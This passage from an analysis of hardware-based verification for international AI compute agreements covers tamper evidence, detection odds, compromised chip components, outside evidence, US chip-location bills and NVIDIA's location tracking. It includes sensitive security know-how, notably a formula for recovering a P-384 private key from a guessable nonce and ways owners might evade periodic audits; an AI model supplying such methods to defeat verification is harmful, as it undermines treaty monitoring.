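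| Protection needed | Secure boot, signed reports, seals and random inspections | The same, plus joint oversight of design and production, and outside evidence | Tamper-responsive enclosures, and licences that expire |

Ansari adds well-funded non-state groups that operate under permissive governments. They can buy tools that extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or that disturb its voltage at a critical moment. Defences against such attacks take up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals, and Ansari doubts that the small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design have room for them.

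### Tamper evidence as the standard

Ansari borrows a standard from nuclear safeguards under which the security required depends on the prover. For companies and non-state groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying, while tampering by states has to leave evidence that somebody can find later. The argument relies on physical attacks being slow, since even a state could hardly edit the circuits of thousands of chips one at a time.

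The memory attacks of 2025 showed that stealing keys can be much faster than editing circuits. To make such thefts harder to hide, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that each device log when it is off and that its owner be required to explain those periods, since a device is easiest to open while it is off.

Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor can affect an entire production run. A seal would not reveal the backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a prover who has corrupted one batch cannot arrange to receive it.

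Petrie and Aarne also think that security is sufficient if most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, which they say made cheating less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

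Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent, though they have failed too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. The agency now considers a wide range of information about each state. For AI chips, the equivalent mistake would be to rely only on checking seals in declared data centres.

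A simple inequality shows when the threat of discovery is enough. Let *q* be the chance of catching the prover in time, *L* what it loses if caught, and *G* what it gains otherwise. Cheating does not pay if

q × L > (1 − q) × G

Cheating with a 95% chance of detection would be worthwhile only if the gain from escaping detection were more than 19 times the loss from being caught. At a 50% chance, the gain would only have to exceed the loss.

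It matters whether the verifier finds tampering before the training run ends. The 10,000 accelerators need 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, so inspections every 90 days give the verifier three chances to find it. A fleet of 100,000 would finish in 29 days, possibly between two inspections.

### When one breach is too many

Deterrence works only if the penalty outweighs the gain, and for some violations it may not. A state that expects a model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept any sanctions. Some violations are also irreversible. If someone steals a model's weights, the verifier can revoke the device's key, but the thief keeps the weights.

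Such a theft might require tampering with very few devices. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and a few may be enough to break rules about fine-tuning or deployment. They propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would have a 63% chance of catching an attacker who altered 1,000 devices, but only a 0.1% chance if the attacker altered a single device.

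To hide a large training run of 10^25 operations, a prover has to falsify the records of about a tenth of the fleet, which even a small random sample is likely to expose. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for limits on training, but it is too weak to protect model weights, which require hardware that keeps the attacker out or erases its keys before the attacker can reach them.

Aarne and Petrie offer some reassurance about small violations, because they expect whoever has the most computing power to stay ahead and to be able to use more capable models to defend against weaker ones. This is less reassuring if a stolen model is one of the most capable.

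### What remains after a compromise

Over the life of an agreement, some part of the system will probably fail. The table assumes that the verifier has found out.

| Compromised part | What fails | What the verifier can still believe | How to restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | Its reports since the last clean inspection | Other devices' reports, except for counts they received from it | Revoke its key, replace it and inspect a sample of the others |
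| A product line's keys | Every new report from that line, and any old one that a thief could have backdated | Reports that the verifier stored before the theft was possible; other product lines | Issue new keys under supervision if the hardware can protect them; otherwise replace the chips |
| The clock | Dates, durations and licences that end on a date | The order of log entries; operation counts that do not depend on time; hashes with outside timestamps | Treat unexplained gaps as full-speed work, repair the clock and set it from signed outside time |
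| The random source | Keys and secret audit choices that the device generated | Audit draws that also used the verifier's random numbers; records from outside the device | Repair or replace the source, generate new keys and repeat the audits |
| The update authority | The rules on every device that installed a false update | Reports from before the update; the new firmware's measurement, if code that nobody can update produces it | Replace the approvers' keys, then install clean firmware |
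| The manufacturer | Certificates, if its signing key leaked; all reports from its chips, if it built in a flaw | Evidence from outside the chips; other manufacturers' chips | Check and recertify every chip, or replace them all if the flaw is in the silicon |

The damage depends mostly on how many devices share the compromised part. Suppose inspectors find one opened enclosure 90 days after the last clean inspection. At full speed, the accelerator inside could have performed only 7.8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. If all 10,000 accelerators are in doubt, they could have performed 7.8 × 10^25. Adding that to the work already on record could easily put the total over the limit, and the verifier could no longer confirm the prover's claim.

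A faulty random source can also expose a key that the device generated properly. P-384 signatures normally require a new secret random number *k* each time. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* comes from the hash of the message, *x* is the private key and *n* is a public constant, then

s = (z + r·x) / k (mod n)

Anyone who can guess *k* can solve this for the private key:

x = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

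A single signature is enough. Some devices avoid the problem by calculating *k* from the private key and the message.

Rollback protection can complicate recovery from a false update. If the attacker gave the false firmware a high version number, devices will reject the last good version, so the approvers have to sign a clean copy with a higher number. If the attacker used the highest possible number, or if the false firmware blocks further updates, someone may have to repair or replace each device in person.

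### Evidence from outside the hardware

Each of these recoveries begins with somebody discovering the problem, and forged reports can look normal. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that they consider largely independent: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that determined provers could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

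Two pieces of evidence are independent if the prover cannot falsify both by the same means. This depends on the prover as well as on the method:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When a company is the prover | When a state is the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Work by chips that are supposedly idle | Independent if the figures come from the grid operator | The state may control the grid, so the verifier needs its own protected meters |
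| Inspections | Missing or altered chips | Independent if inspectors arrive unannounced | Independent if inspectors also choose what to test and bring their own instruments |
| Purchase records | Chips that the prover never declared | Mostly independent, though resellers can forge papers | Foreign sellers' records are independent; domestic chipmakers' are not |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Independent if the law protects them | Independent, but the state can threaten them and their families |
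| Foreign intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Usually unnecessary | Independent, but hard to show to third parties |

If each accelerator uses 700 watts, as an H100 does at full load, the fleet draws 7 megawatts, or 168,000 kWh a day, not counting cooling. An operator would find it hard to hide that much power use during the 89 days when its chips were supposedly off. But power use does not show what the chips were computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it raises false alarms.

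*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in another country would probably arrive late or not at all. Requesting 30 chips would very probably expose an owner who had moved a tenth of the fleet elsewhere. Sending that many needn't be much of a burden. One American computing centre had to physically replace 0.45% of its GPUs each year, which would be 45 in a fleet of 10,000.

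**Whistleblowers** are more useful when a violation involves many people. If each participant has a 2% chance of reporting it, the sampling formula gives a 55% chance of at least one report when there are 40 participants, but only 6% when there are three. A scheme that needs only a few technicians and an interposer is therefore much safer for the prover than one that involves a whole department. The formula assumes that people act independently, but a state can choose its most loyal staff and frighten all of them at once.

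A verifier should look for causes that could make several kinds of evidence fail together. If the manufacturer is dishonest, both its certificates and its sales records become unreliable. If the prover controls the building, it may be able to tamper with the power meters, the cameras and the chips. Evidence from a customs office abroad or a former employee does not share these weaknesses.

### What is in use and what the law requires

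Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

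The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. On-chip operation counters, proof of how a model was trained, guarantee processors and off-switches all need further research. Ansari also put attestation of AI workloads in this group, partly because confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has since removed that obstacle within a server.

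Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If development began in December 2026, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that governments may have less influence by then, because they can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

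None of the laws that Ansari compared requires hardware attestation. Developers of models above the EU's threshold have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the law relies on their own operation counts.

US lawmakers have focused on the location of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, but it was not yet law.

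According to Newsroom America, the act would accept attestations from companies as well as signal-delay checks and on-site audits. Rehman objects that the committee's text requires only "periodic" audits, so an owner who knows the date could move evidence off-site beforehand. Any of these methods would show where a chip is but not what it computes.

NVIDIA has acted before Congress. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location from signal delays and data about the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now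 comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also send inspectors to some sites.

This is probably the closest thing to large-scale hardware verification now in use, but it is a condition a company sets for its customers, not a legal duty. A smuggler would leave the software off. The method therefore depends on NVIDIA to know which chips should be reporting and to investigate when one stops.

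### Surveillance, shutdown and foreign control

NVIDIA describes its expanded programme as strengthening oversight of how customers worldwide deploy and access its technology. For a cloud company in Malaysia, this means an American supplier collects data from its servers under rules the cloud company had no part in making. Server owners might accept this as a condition of getting chips, but a government is more likely to see it as a threat to its sovereignty.

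**Surveillance.** Records of computing can reveal a company's research plans or a state's military projects. Ansari also warns that officials could misuse chip registries, and that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors and academic researchers. Local checking would keep records private by having the device test them itself and release only the conclusion. This protects an honest owner only while the checks pass, because the verifier will want to see more after a failure or a false alarm. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt most users.

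**Remote shutdown** worries owners even more. In one licensing scheme Ansari describes, a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the fleet in the running example would need 79 years to reach 10^26 operations, so whoever issues the licences could end a country's AI development by letting them expire. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one government to hold this power, and points out that the IAEA cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

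The simplest reply is to build hardware that only produces evidence. If states also want the hardware to enforce rules, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any action. This reassures the states that have a vote, but a country that imports all its chips may not get one. To such a country, a committee of chip-producing allies is not much better than a single government.

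The fear of **hidden foreign control** is that the monitoring hardware contains a backdoor. Open designs help because anyone can check them for backdoors, but publication may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. They suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a subtle weakness harder to introduce.

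If the two sides can't work together that closely, each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want those enclosures to be strong. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend this for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in one could let its maker restrict the other side's accelerators. They suggest fitting every accelerator with two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the accelerator if the processors' outputs differ. This might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Neither side could then secretly approve forbidden work, but either could still stop the other's accelerators, because both processors must agree.
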